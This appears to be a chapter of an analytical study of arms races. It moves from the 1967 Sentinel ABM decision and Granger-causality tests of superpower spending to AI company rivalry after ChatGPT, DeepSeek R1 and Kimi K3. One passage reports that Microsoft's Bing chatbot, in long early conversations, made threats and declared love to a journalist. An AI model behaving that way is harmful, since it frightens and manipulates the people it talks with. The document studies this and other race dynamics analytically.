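McNamara's San Francisco speech is hard to explain as a reaction to the Soviet Union. After warning against missile defence, he announced that the United States would build a "thin" system against an attack by China, which had no intercontinental missiles. The system would cost about $5 billion, according to a press report, *U.S. to Build Missile Defense but Still Wants Arms Controls*. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson*, Rostow (1967) describes a telephone call with McNamara, who was drafting the speech by early August and doubted the dates officials gave for a Chinese missile. The two men also discussed senators who were worried about a stalemate.

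Halperin (1972), in *The Decision to Deploy the ABM*, calls the speech the most puzzling event in the affair and looks for the explanation in bureaucratic and domestic politics. Four such explanations are common, and each makes at least one prediction that the action-reaction model does not.

Rivalry between the armed services should lead each of them to favour the weapons it would control, whatever the Soviet Union is building. The Army was responsible for ABMs, and the Air Force for land-based missiles and bombers. Consistent with this prediction, Time's *The Missing Card* reported in 1967 that the Air Force favoured a thin defence and greater reliance on offensive weapons. Les Aspin, a congressman, said that the Pentagon's competition was always between the services and never with the Soviet Union. Wohlstetter replied that bureaucratic rivalry does not have to raise spending, because other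 parts of the government compete for the same money and some officials are employed to cut it. He also thought bureaucracies were more likely to be sluggish than to spend freely on new ideas.

Contractors want orders most when an existing production line is about to run out of work. If their influence mattered most, new programmes should follow the end of old ones, even in years without alarming news from Moscow. Convair's lobbying over the missile gap is harder to separate from a reaction to the Soviet Union, because the company exploited the Soviet threat and needed it to make its case.

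McNamara himself described technical momentum in the San Francisco speech, saying that when a weapon worked well, there was pressure from many directions to buy far more of it than was prudent. If so, the date of a successful test should predict deployment better than the rival's actions do. Wohlstetter responded by listing projects the United States had dropped after spending large sums, including a nuclear-powered aircraft, the XB-70 bomber and the Skybolt missile. His list refutes the claim that governments build everything they can, but it does not rule out a bias towards building things that work.

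If elections influenced US arms decisions, the timing of those decisions should show it. McNamara announced the Sentinel ABM system fourteen months before a presidential election, the missile gap faded from politics soon after one, and Reagan's 1980 campaign promised to meet a growing Soviet threat. The Sentinel decision fits this explanation best, because neither Soviet nor Chinese news explains why McNamara acted against his own argument that month.

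MIRVs are the best case for telling reaction apart from the domestic explanations, because the original reason for them, Soviet missile defence, largely disappeared. According to Halperin and Stone, within about a year of McNamara's 1968 statement nearly all intelligence analysts had accepted that the Soviet system outside Moscow could not stop missiles. The 1972 treaty then ruled out a nationwide Soviet defence. The United States still went on adding warheads through the 1970s, when a pure reaction to ABMs should have led it to buy fewer MIRVs or none. Soviet ABMs explain much of why the programme began, but it continued more because of momentum, the wish to cover more targets and the Soviet missile buildup.

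### What statistical tests found

From the 1970s onwards, political scientists tried to settle the matter with data. Simply comparing the two countries' budgets is not enough, because any two growing series will rise together. A better method uses an idea from the economist Clive Granger. Soviet spending "Granger-causes" American spending if past Soviet figures improve a forecast of American spending that already uses past American figures. In its simplest form, the researcher fits

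xₜ = c + αxₜ₋₁ + βyₜ₋₁ + error

where xₜ is American spending in year t and yₜ₋₁ is Soviet spending the year before, and checks whether β could be zero. The researcher then does the same with the countries exchanged. Despite its name, the test is about prediction. A war in Asia that raised Soviet budgets in one year and American budgets in the next would pass it without any reaction between the two.

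Stephen Majeski, David Jones and John Freeman were among those who applied this approach to arms races in the early 1980s. The results disappointed supporters of the action-reaction model. A summary on Grantome, written for a research project later in the decade, called it surprising that statistical tests had found little hard evidence that the superpowers were reacting to each other.

A real reaction might not show up in budget data for several reasons. The Cold War provides only about forty annual budgets, which also paid for the Vietnam War and for Soviet divisions on the Chinese border. The delay between deciding to build a weapon and finishing it varies by type of weapon. Total spending can stay flat while a government moves money from bombers to missiles in response to its rival. And if some threats increase spending while others discourage it, as Wohlstetter argued, the average response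 may be close to zero.

A more interesting reason is that governments look ahead. Suppose Soviet spending each year is ρ times the previous year's, plus a surprise e:

yₜ = ρyₜ₋₁ + eₜ

Suppose also that American intelligence learns of the surprise in time for the same year's budget, and that the United States always spends k times what the Soviet Union spends, so that xₜ = kyₜ. Substituting one equation into the other gives

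xₜ = ρxₜ₋₁ + keₜ

Past Soviet spending has dropped out. Last year's American budget already contains everything that last year's Soviet budget could add to the forecast, so β is zero however large k is. American spending is entirely a reaction here, and the test finds none. The two budgets would rise and fall together within each year, but a common cause could produce the same pattern. (If other things also affect American spending, some sign of the lagged reaction returns, though forty figures may be too few to detect it.)

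When a government acts on a forecast, its reaction can come before the action it expects. The United States began deploying MIRVs to counter Soviet defences that did not yet exist. If those defences had appeared later, American warheads would have looked like their cause in the test. Because the Soviet Union never built most of them, the data contain an American reaction with no Soviet action before or after it.

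McGinnis and Williams (1989), in *Change and Stability in Superpower Rivalry*, included this kind of foresight in their explanation. They used a vector autoregression, a set of equations in which past values of every variable help to predict each one, to analyze American and Soviet military spending, the hostility of each country's diplomacy and American national income. They concluded that the two governments behaved roughly like rational states that formed good expectations of each other's future conduct. This "sophisticated reaction", as they called it, works through policy debates in which people weigh future threats against the cost of meeting them.

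This may be right, but the evidence for it is less decisive than it sounds, because two governments that ignored each other would also show little delayed reaction in their budgets. Including hostility in the analysis helps, since diplomacy can change in a week and might reveal a new expectation before any budget does. But the theory assumes that each side predicted the other fairly well, whereas American officials made large mistakes in the same direction for years, as Wohlstetter's forecasts and the later CIA errors show.

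Those mistakes make the choice of data important. The Soviet Union did not publish believable military budgets, so researchers have to rely on Western estimates, which the CIA later revised. According to the figures officials had in 1980, Soviet spending was growing by 4 or 5 percent a year, and the United States increased its own. According to the figures available after 1983, Soviet spending growth was slowing while the United States increased its spending. The same American decisions can therefore look like a reaction in the first data set but not in the second. In their 1986 study of American defence spending and the "Soviet estimate", Charles Ostrom and Robin Marra focused on perceptions and found a response. Their approach is suited to studying what American leaders were reacting to, while revised figures are better for judging whether those leaders' perceptions were accurate.

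Before they acquired nuclear weapons, India and Pakistan seemed to fit the action-reaction model better than the superpowers did, perhaps because each could compare its army with that of a neighbour it had fought, although India also had to consider China. Nuclear weapons may also help explain why the evidence that the United States and the Soviet Union reacted to each other is weak. A country that can already destroy its rival's cities has less need to match each new weapon, and McNamara's own figures implied that the United States could destroy Soviet cities several times over.

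## ChatGPT and Google's response, 2022 to 2023

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could use online for free. Google, which had unreleased chatbots of its own, announced a rival ten weeks later. It merged its two AI laboratories in spring 2023 and launched a new family of models before the end of the year. Many people date the AI race from ChatGPT, much as people once dated the naval race from HMS *Dreadnought*.

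### What was new on 30 November

OpenAI (2022) explained in its launch post that it had made ChatGPT by further training a model from its GPT-3.5 series, which had finished its main training early that year. Developers had been paying for access to other GPT-3.5 models for months. OpenAI also had a much better unreleased model, GPT-4, which had finished training in August 2022, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

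Google had demonstrated LaMDA, a language model trained on dialogue, in May 2021. In June 2022 one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, told the *Washington Post* that he believed LaMDA was sentient. Google disagreed and later dismissed him, but the episode showed how convincing the model could be. That August the company let some members of the public try LaMDA in a few restricted demonstrations. DeepMind, the London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, described a chatbot called Sparrow in September but did not release it.

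OpenAI did not expect much from ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced it as "an early demo" and "very much a research release" (reprinted in Willison, 2025). Greg Brockman, the company's president, later told *Forbes* that nobody there had been "that enamored by it".

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which was written with access to OpenAI's records, reports that more than a million people had registered for ChatGPT by 5 December 2022. The best-known figure, 100 million monthly users in January 2023, is less certain. The investment bank UBS estimated it using data from the web analytics firm Similarweb, as reported in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023). UBS also estimated 57 million users by the end of December. TikTok took nine months to reach 100 million users and Instagram took two and a half years, according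 to ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023). By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT had over 100 million weekly users after one year. The January estimate may be somewhat off, but all of these figures show very fast growth.

ChatGPT's release, like Sputnik's launch, introduced the public in one day to a technology that had existed for some time. Google's engineers already knew what a chatbot could do, but they learned how many people wanted one and how readily those people put up with its mistakes.

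### The chatbot Anthropic kept back

ChatGPT may itself have been a reaction to a competitor. According to Reuters' *OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), OpenAI heard in late 2022 that Anthropic, founded the year before by former OpenAI employees, was working on a chatbot. Altman immediately told his staff to fast-track a competing product, and ChatGPT came out two weeks later.

Reuters relied on four unnamed people remembering events from more than three years earlier. But the *New York Times* had published a similar account in February 2023, in which OpenAI's staff were suddenly told in mid-November to release a chatbot, partly because some executives feared a rival would release one first. *Forbes*, also in February, reported that OpenAI had shelved its chatbot in the autumn and returned to it when more specialised products failed to catch on inside the company. Both accounts could be true. OpenAI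 may have gone back to the chatbot because the alternatives failed, and then hurried because it feared a rival.

OpenAI was right that Anthropic had a chatbot. Anthropic disclosed in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to deploy Claude only once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. So OpenAI may have made the same mistake as Korolev, who was right that the Americans could launch a satellite in 1956 but wrong that they were trying to. But OpenAI may have been partly right about Anthropic's intentions. By March 2023 Anthropic had spent some months testing Claude with partner companies such as Notion and Quora, though it is not clear when it decided to run these tests.

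If Anthropic had launched the first Claude as soon as it was ready, the rush that began in December 2022 might have begun six months earlier. The delay may therefore have been useful, though people sometimes cite it as proof that holding a model back is useless because somebody else will release one anyway, as happened here. How much sooner the rush would have begun depends on how good the first Claude was and whether the public would have taken to it, and outsiders can't judge either.

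If Reuters' account is accurate, Anthropic provoked a rival by building a model that other people heard about, without releasing anything. Even a cautious developer may therefore have affected its competitors before it decides whether to release a finished model. Better secrecy would reduce that effect, but Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that hidden capabilities also make it harder for firms to sustain mutual restraint.

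### Google's "code red"

In mid-December, Google's managers explained to employees why the company had not released a chatbot. Jeff Dean, its head of AI, said Google had to move more conservatively than a small startup because it had more "reputational risk", according to CNBC. Google also earned most of its money from advertisements beside search results, and a chatbot that answers questions directly could lead fewer people to see them.

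A week later the *New York Times* reported that Google regarded ChatGPT as a "code red" threat to its search business. According to the newspaper, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had "upended" the work of many teams (SiliconANGLE, *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI's chatbot*, 2022). He reassigned several of them to develop and launch AI products, according to the World Economic Forum's *Google just revealed its long-awaited ChatGPT rival* (2023). Google planned to unveil about 20 such products during 2023 and to demonstrate a version of its search engine with a chatbot. Business Insider's *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback* (2023) summarises reports that the two founders, who had stepped back from the company in 2019, joined meetings about its AI strategy.

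On 6 February 2023, Pichai (2023) announced a chatbot called Bard in *An important next step on our AI journey*, but only "trusted testers" could use it at first. He had promised investors the previous week that Google's latest AI would reach the public "very soon" (Bove, 2023, *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*). Popular Science's *Google's own upcoming AI chatbot* reported that Bard ran on a lightweight version of LaMDA that needed less computing power. Google's first reply to ChatGPT was therefore weaker than its best model.

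One example in the announcement was a question about which James Webb Space Telescope discoveries to describe to a nine-year-old. In a promotional animation, Bard's answer credited the telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but a telescope in Chile had taken such a picture in 2004. Reuters reported the error on 8 February, and Alphabet's shares fell by almost 8 percent that day, reducing its market value by about $100 billion.

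The mistake was probably not the only cause of the fall in Alphabet's share price. Microsoft had unveiled a chatbot for its search engine, Bing, the day before, and Google had just held a presentation in Paris that disappointed many viewers. Bing's demonstration also contained errors, including wrong figures from a clothing company's accounts, but Microsoft's shares did not fall in the same way when a researcher found them. Investors seem to have worried more about whether Google could defend its search business than about accuracy.

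Google prepared Bard as its answer to ChatGPT, but OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-4, a week before Bard opened to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March 2023. Pichai told the *New York Times* that Google had entered a "souped-up Civic" in a race against more powerful cars.

More ambitious steps followed over the rest of the year.

| Step | Date | What it affected | What existed before ChatGPT |
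|---|---|---|---|
| Teams moved to AI products | December 2022 | Research and release | Pichai dates Google's focus on AI to about 2017, but these teams had other work |
| Bard | February and March 2023 | Release | LaMDA, since 2021 |
| Google Brain joined DeepMind to form Google DeepMind | 20 April 2023 | Research | Both laboratories already trained large language models, mostly separately |
| Gemini, a new family of models | Announced 10 May, released 6 December 2023 | Research, then release | Google had published a large model, PaLM, in April 2022 and would surely have built a successor |
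| Alphabet's capital expenditure of $32.3 billion | 2023 | Spending | $31.5 billion in 2022, up from $24.6 billion in 2021 |

Google escalated most clearly in research. It had owned DeepMind since 2014 without combining it with Google Brain, its California laboratory, and the two had competed for computing power and credit. The Information reported in March 2023 that they had put aside their rivalry to build Gemini together and catch up with OpenAI. Even without ChatGPT, Google would have trained a new model, but it probably would not have merged the laboratories that spring.

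Alphabet's spending shows almost no reaction in the first year. Its capital expenditure grew by more than a quarter in 2022 but by less than 3 percent in 2023, and in January 2023 it announced 12,000 job cuts. The total understates the change, because the company was spending less on offices and more on computers. It had also invested about $300 million in Anthropic, but the *Financial Times* dated that deal to late 2022, perhaps before ChatGPT came out. Capital expenditure jumped to $52.5 billion in 2024. That may be a delayed reaction to OpenAI, but by then customers were also asking Google for AI computing, and every large cloud company was spending more.

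### Making Google dance

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, openly wanted Google to react. "I want people to know that we made them dance," he told The Verge on the day of the Bing launch.

Nadella had a commercial reason to provoke Google. Google had nearly all of the search market and Bing had only about 3 percent, so Microsoft had little to lose if chatbots made searching more expensive or less profitable. He told the *Financial Times* that extra income from search was a bonus for Microsoft, whereas Google had to protect everything it already earned. A Richardson model leaves out this motive because its countries never gain from making their rivals arm.

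Microsoft's plans also predate ChatGPT. Jordi Ribas, who ran Bing's engineering, wrote in February 2023 that OpenAI had shown Microsoft its next model the previous summer. The new Bing ran on that model, GPT-4. Newspapers had reported in October 2022 that Microsoft was negotiating a further investment in OpenAI, and in January 2023 Microsoft announced a deal reportedly worth $10 billion. Even if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, Google would probably have faced a chatbot in a rival search engine by the spring or summer of 2023. Google might have responded a few months later and with less panic, since Bing never attracted as many users as ChatGPT did.

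The loss of search business that Google feared did not happen, at least not soon. Bing's share of searches stayed below 4 percent throughout 2023, by StatCounter's estimate, and Google's search revenue rose from about $162 billion in 2022 to $175 billion in 2023. Google had judged ChatGPT's abilities fairly accurately, since anyone could try it, but seems to have overestimated how quickly it would take business from search. Google's defenders could argue that it kept its customers partly because it responded.

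### What OpenAI knew about provoking rivals

OpenAI had considered such reactions before it launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* defined "acceleration risk" as the danger that racing would lower safety standards, spread bad practices and bring powerful AI sooner. OpenAI gave this risk as one reason for spending six months on safety work before the launch.

OpenAI also recruited forecasters with good records in prediction contests and asked them how different ways of launching GPT-4 would affect acceleration. They expected less acceleration if OpenAI waited another six months, and also if it publicised GPT-4 less than GPT-3. OpenAI did not wait, and because it published no estimate of the size of either effect, outsiders cannot tell how much the delay would have helped.

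OpenAI added that recent experience had shown the limits of quiet launches, especially when a new ability is easy for people to use. It did not name ChatGPT, but no other launch fits as well. Altman had announced the chatbot in a few modest posts, but OpenAI could not control what users told each other, and within weeks ChatGPT had caused an emergency at Google.

The launch of GPT-4 also shows that close dates can be misleading evidence that one company was reacting to another. On the same day, Anthropic released Claude and Google announced that it would sell developers access to PaLM, but all three companies had trained their models months earlier.

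### Cutting corners

Google's most worrying reaction was to shorten its safety reviews. In January 2023 the *New York Times* described an internal presentation about a "Green Lane", a faster route through fairness and ethics checks, and about "recalibrating" the level of risk Google would accept. In April Bloomberg reported that the head of Google's AI principles team had overruled colleagues who thought Bard was not ready. She replied that she had passed their concerns, with some of her own, to senior managers, who approved a limited experimental launch. Nobody can say how many weeks Google saved without knowing how long it had meant to test Bard. But Google had kept LaMDA almost entirely from the public for a year and a half, and it released LaMDA's successor less than two months after promising it to investors.

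Microsoft was in a hurry too. In the new Bing's first ten days, long conversations sometimes produced threats, and one ended with a declaration of love to a journalist. Microsoft then limited conversations to five exchanges.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han used the laboratory game to test whether falling behind makes people more willing to take such risks. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and analysed data from 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each player ran an imaginary company and in every round chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and also earned more in that round. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

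Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, far more than the players could earn from the rounds. But the winner might suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk of this rose with how often the winner had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

The preregistered predictions failed. Players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent, and a separate test of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices. In a group added later, with a maximum risk of 10 percent, the figure was 64 percent. The results about the race itself come from later exploratory analysis.

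The strongest of these results concerns players copying their opponents. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to 65 percent. In a second analysis, which allowed for lasting differences between pairs, the ratio fell to about 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance.

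The effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.113) when the researchers left each player's first choice out of the model. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again. Part of this difference may not come from being ahead, because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so the leaders include many people who simply prefer it.

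The rules are also a flawed model of AI companies because only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player far behind had little to fear from choosing Unsafe. A company in second place that releases a dangerous product still has to live with the consequences. The researchers also point out that the game was short and had only two players, and that all the danger fell on the person who took the risk, whereas an AI accident could hurt everyone.

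The experiment is therefore slightly better evidence for imitation than for desperation. Google's behaviour fits both explanations. It was behind in public use, and it had just seen a smaller company gain millions of users by releasing a chatbot that made things up.

### The roles reversed

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 to excellent reviews and benchmark scores. At the start of December, OpenAI's Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to his staff. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges*, noted the similarity to Google's alarm over ChatGPT three years earlier.

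In 2022 Google had no public chatbot and hurried to release one. OpenAI instead needed to keep the users it had, who numbered more than 700 million a week by July 2025, according to Chatterji and colleagues. Newspapers reported that Altman's memo postponed work on advertising, on shopping and health assistants, and on a personalised daily briefing called Pulse, so that more people could work on making ChatGPT faster and more reliable. Moving staff to the main product was a smaller escalation than merging two laboratories.

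OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, told reporters that the company had been working on the model for many months, although the release looked like an immediate answer to Google. She said the extra staff had helped, but that the code red was not why the model came out that week. On the same day Altman told CNBC that Gemini 3 had affected OpenAI's business less than the company had feared.

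## DeepSeek R1, January 2025

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a company that a Chinese hedge fund had set up less than two years earlier, released an AI model called R1. It did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics problems and cost developers about a twenty-seventh as much to use. On 27 January Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI companies use to train their models, lost about $589 billion in market value. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls this the largest one-day loss in stock market history.

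Unlike ChatGPT, which had frightened a competitor, R1 frightened investors. They feared almost the opposite of an arms race. If a small company could build such a model for less than $6 million, US companies might have ordered far too many chips.

### A month of warning

The $6 million figure was already a month old when the market fell. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the cost of training V3, the model underneath R1, at $5.576 million, but hardly anyone outside the industry noticed. Days after the fall, Dario Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3 was the real innovation and should have caught people's attention in December, as it had caught Anthropic's. DeepSeek had also put a preview of R1 online in November.

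R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. To teach V3 to do this, DeepSeek had it attempt each problem many times, scored most of the attempts automatically (for example, by checking the final number or running the code), and adjusted the model towards the attempts that scored well. OpenAI had shown that reasoning models worked when it previewed o1 in September 2024, but it hid o1's chain of thought from users. DeepSeek displayed R1's, which Amodei suspects was one of the main reasons for the excitement.

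*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's free app had reached the top of the app store charts by 27 January. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) finds that share prices moved only after download figures and outside analyses had circulated. From the close on Friday 24 January to the close on Monday, Nvidia fell by 17 percent and the Nasdaq 100 index by 3 percent, while Meta, one of Nvidia's biggest customers, rose by 1.9 percent. That pattern suggests investors expected weaker chip sales, rather than that they thought a Chinese company had beaten the American ones. However, these moves came during earnings season, and Taboga does not try to isolate how much of the fall R1 caused.

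### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek calculated its figure by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. This covers only the final training of V3. It leaves out earlier research and failed experiments, as DeepSeek stated in the report, as well as salaries and the second stage of training that turned V3 into R1. *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the second stage cost about $1 million. DeepSeek later put the main part of it at $294,000. On the company's own figures, the two stages together cost about $5.9 million, so people who quoted "under $6 million" for R1 were roughly right, although the number they had read was for V3.

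Some people accused DeepSeek of hiding its true costs, but outsiders could check the claim. V3 has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), of which it uses only 37 billion for each token, or fragment of text. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, and DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

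DeepSeek's 2,048 chips could have trained V3 in the reported 55 days while running at about 23 percent of their theoretical speed. Epoch AI considered that rate unremarkable and found no evidence of underreporting. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to predict 2.5 million chip hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. Both checks rely on the number of training tokens DeepSeek reported.

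DeepSeek probably reported the figure honestly, but many people mistakenly compared the cost of one training run with the billions that US companies spend on everything. *DeepSeek Debates*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on chips and had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper generation. Amodei, relying on the same reported number of chips, valued them at about $1 billion. He also disclosed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's main model at the time, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. An outside estimate put GPT-4's training cost at $79 million. When training costs are compared with each other, DeepSeek's was perhaps five to fifteen times lower than those of well-known US models, rather than hundreds of times lower.

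R1's low price misled people in a similar way. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1, and DeepSeek charged $2.19 for R1. Epoch AI thought most of the difference came from OpenAI's profit margin.

### Was R1 ahead of the trend?

DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that its model matched o1 in mathematics but trailed it on Aider, a test of practical programming. Epoch AI counted eleven benchmarks with scores for both models, and o1 scored higher on six. Companies tend to publish favorable results, so o1 was probably a little better overall. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On DeepSeek's r1*, also rated R1 slightly below o1. OpenAI had already demonstrated a much stronger model, o3, on 20 December 2024.

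Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, wrote that "naive extrapolation" could have predicted R1's performance. The source for this is Amodei's essay, whose argument is mostly about cost. He assumed that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold each year. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, gives figures that lead to the same rate. Better algorithms halve the computing needed every eight months, and better chips double the performance per dollar every two years. In one year that makes

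2^(12/8) × 2^(12/24) = 2² = 4

DeepSeek trained V3 roughly a year after the US models that Amodei compared it with, so on the ordinary trend a model of equal quality should have cost about a quarter as much. Amodei judged V3 to be somewhat worse, by an amount worth another factor of two, so it should have cost about an eighth as much. Eight times V3's $5.6 million is about $45 million, which is consistent with "a few tens of millions" for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

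Amodei was judging a competitor, didn't disclose Sonnet's exact cost and guessed at the factor of two, but the conclusion holds even if his estimates were well off. If V3 was as good as Sonnet, and Sonnet cost $45 million, then DeepSeek beat the trend by a factor of two. Since the trend was a fourfold improvement per year, that is six months of progress. This would be impressive engineering, but it wouldn't justify revaluing the chip industry overnight. Epoch AI, which had less at stake, thought DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading US companies.

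R1 therefore differs from the missile gap, in which Americans believed in weapons that did not exist. R1 was about as good as people thought, and anyone could try it, but people overestimated how far it had departed from a trend that specialists already knew. Nobody could have predicted from the trend, though, that the first company to reach this point would be Chinese.

### What the rivals did

On 27 January Sam Altman called R1 an impressive model and promised that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, on 31 January. Mercer and colleagues describe this as a response to R1, but OpenAI had shown o3-mini in December, and Altman had said on 17 January, three days before R1 came out, that it would ship in a couple of weeks.

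Altman never said which releases he had brought forward. Mowshowitz, writing before the crash, expected the full o3 within a month or two. OpenAI released it in mid-April, nearly three months after R1, so the company does not seem to have hurried its best model.

| Announcement | Date in 2025 | Was it already planned? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's $80 billion for AI data centres | 3 January | Yes, it came before R1 |
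| Stargate, up to $500 billion of data centres for OpenAI | 21 January | Yes, the partners had prepared it for months |
| Meta's capital spending of $60–65 billion | 24 January | Almost certainly, and it came before the market fell |
| o3-mini | 31 January | Yes, Altman had promised it on 17 January |
| Alphabet's $75 billion and Amazon's $100 billion or so of capital spending | 4 and 6 February | Probably for the most part |
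| A fuller view of o3-mini's reasoning | 6 February | Apparently not |
| OpenAI's open-weight models | August | Apparently not |

The last two rows are the best evidence of a reaction. When users asked Altman on Reddit whether OpenAI would show more of its models' reasoning, he said yes and gave "credit to R1 for updating us". He also said that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open models. In August it released two language models whose weights (the trained parameters) anyone could download, its first since 2019. These steps made OpenAI more open, but they don't show that it trained its next model any sooner, although open weights help other developers catch up.

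The Information reported that Meta had formed four groups of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had achieved its results. In China, Alibaba released a new model on 29 January, the first day of the Lunar New Year, when most of the country was on holiday. Reuters took the unusual date as a sign of pressure from DeepSeek. Alibaba's release is more likely to have been hurried than o3-mini's, though nobody outside Alibaba knows what date was originally planned.

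Investors had expected cheaper training to reduce spending on chips. Amodei argued that it would increase spending, because a company that can get more from each dollar will train a better model instead of saving the money. He runs an AI company and has an interest in saying this, but sales rose as he predicted. According to Taboga, Nvidia's revenue went from $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later. Falling costs would have raised spending even without R1, so the increase doesn't mean that companies were spending out of fear of DeepSeek.

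### Washington and the chips

President Trump said on 27 January that DeepSeek should be a "wake-up call" for American industry and that cheaper AI was a good thing. He had ordered his officials to write a national AI plan four days earlier, so alarm over DeepSeek did not prompt the plan, which appeared in July.

The main policy dispute was over export controls, which had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding China up by forcing its engineers to be efficient. Lin and Heim replied to this kind of argument a week later. DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rules and which Lin and Heim thought matched the restricted chips. The US government did not ban the H800 until October 2023, so they argued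 that R1 was weak evidence of what tight controls would do. They added that if scarcity produced better ideas, startups with few chips would be leading the field.

That last point is too strong, because scarcity can push a capable company towards efficiency without putting it in the lead. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes Chinese companies staying close behind their rivals through efficiency, with a small fraction of the computing power.

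Each side thought R1 confirmed what it already believed. Amodei had called for tighter export controls a few weeks before R1's release, and afterward he wrote that R1 made them more important. The US government restricted sales of another Nvidia chip, the H20, in April 2025, but it dropped a broad set of new export rules in May and allowed H20 sales again in July.

### A Sputnik moment?

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, wrote on 26 January that R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment", and newspapers soon repeated the phrase. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former head of Google China, had already compared the victories of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, to Sputnik. He thought the victories had spurred China to invest in AI.

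The comparison to Sputnik is right about timing, because the public learned of both technologies late. The Soviet rocket had flown before it launched the satellite that drew public attention in 1957, and DeepSeek had published its methods weeks or months before its app drew attention in 2025. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that the mistaken reactions came from people who had not followed the technology and were paying attention because the model was Chinese.

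In other ways R1 was unlike Sputnik. The Soviet Union was first into orbit, whereas DeepSeek had largely reproduced something OpenAI had announced four months earlier. R1 was a reaction, or at least an imitation, so treating January 2025 as the first move is arbitrary. DeepSeek also gave its work away. Two days before his Sputnik remark, Andreessen had called R1 "a profound gift to the world". American engineers could run the model on their own computers and read how DeepSeek had made it, which helped the companies R1 was supposed to threaten.

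DeepSeek also depended on American chips, so the US government could try to slow it down. Eisenhower could respond to Sputnik only by building more, because the Soviet rocket programme did not use American parts. In Richardson's equations, slowing a rival means raising its fatigue coefficient, b, rather than one's own level, x.

### Kimi K3 and the question of copying

On 16 July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3. It was far more capable than R1 and ranked third, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from many tests. *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* (Liu, 2026) reported concern in Silicon Valley that the Chinese were now only weeks behind. The Nasdaq 100 fell by 3.1 percent, almost exactly as much as in January 2025, but this time immediately. Nvidia lost only 4.6 percent. Two of Moonshot's Chinese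 competitors fell the most, Zhipu by 35 percent and MiniMax by 17 percent. K3 cost about half as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, so it gave investors a new competitor to worry about but no reason to expect a collapse in demand for chips. Other news makes the comparison with January 2025 less clear. Chip shares were already falling, the conflict between the United States and Iran had flared up again, and *月之暗面带来"第三次冲击"* (象先志, 2026) notes that restrictions on selling Zhipu and MiniMax shares had just expired.

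Within days of K3's release, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8 Max, according to *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026), and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook K3 on the index. That was too little time for K3 to have affected anything more than the release dates. Taboga mentions speculation that US companies keep finished models in reserve for such occasions, but found no public evidence that they do.

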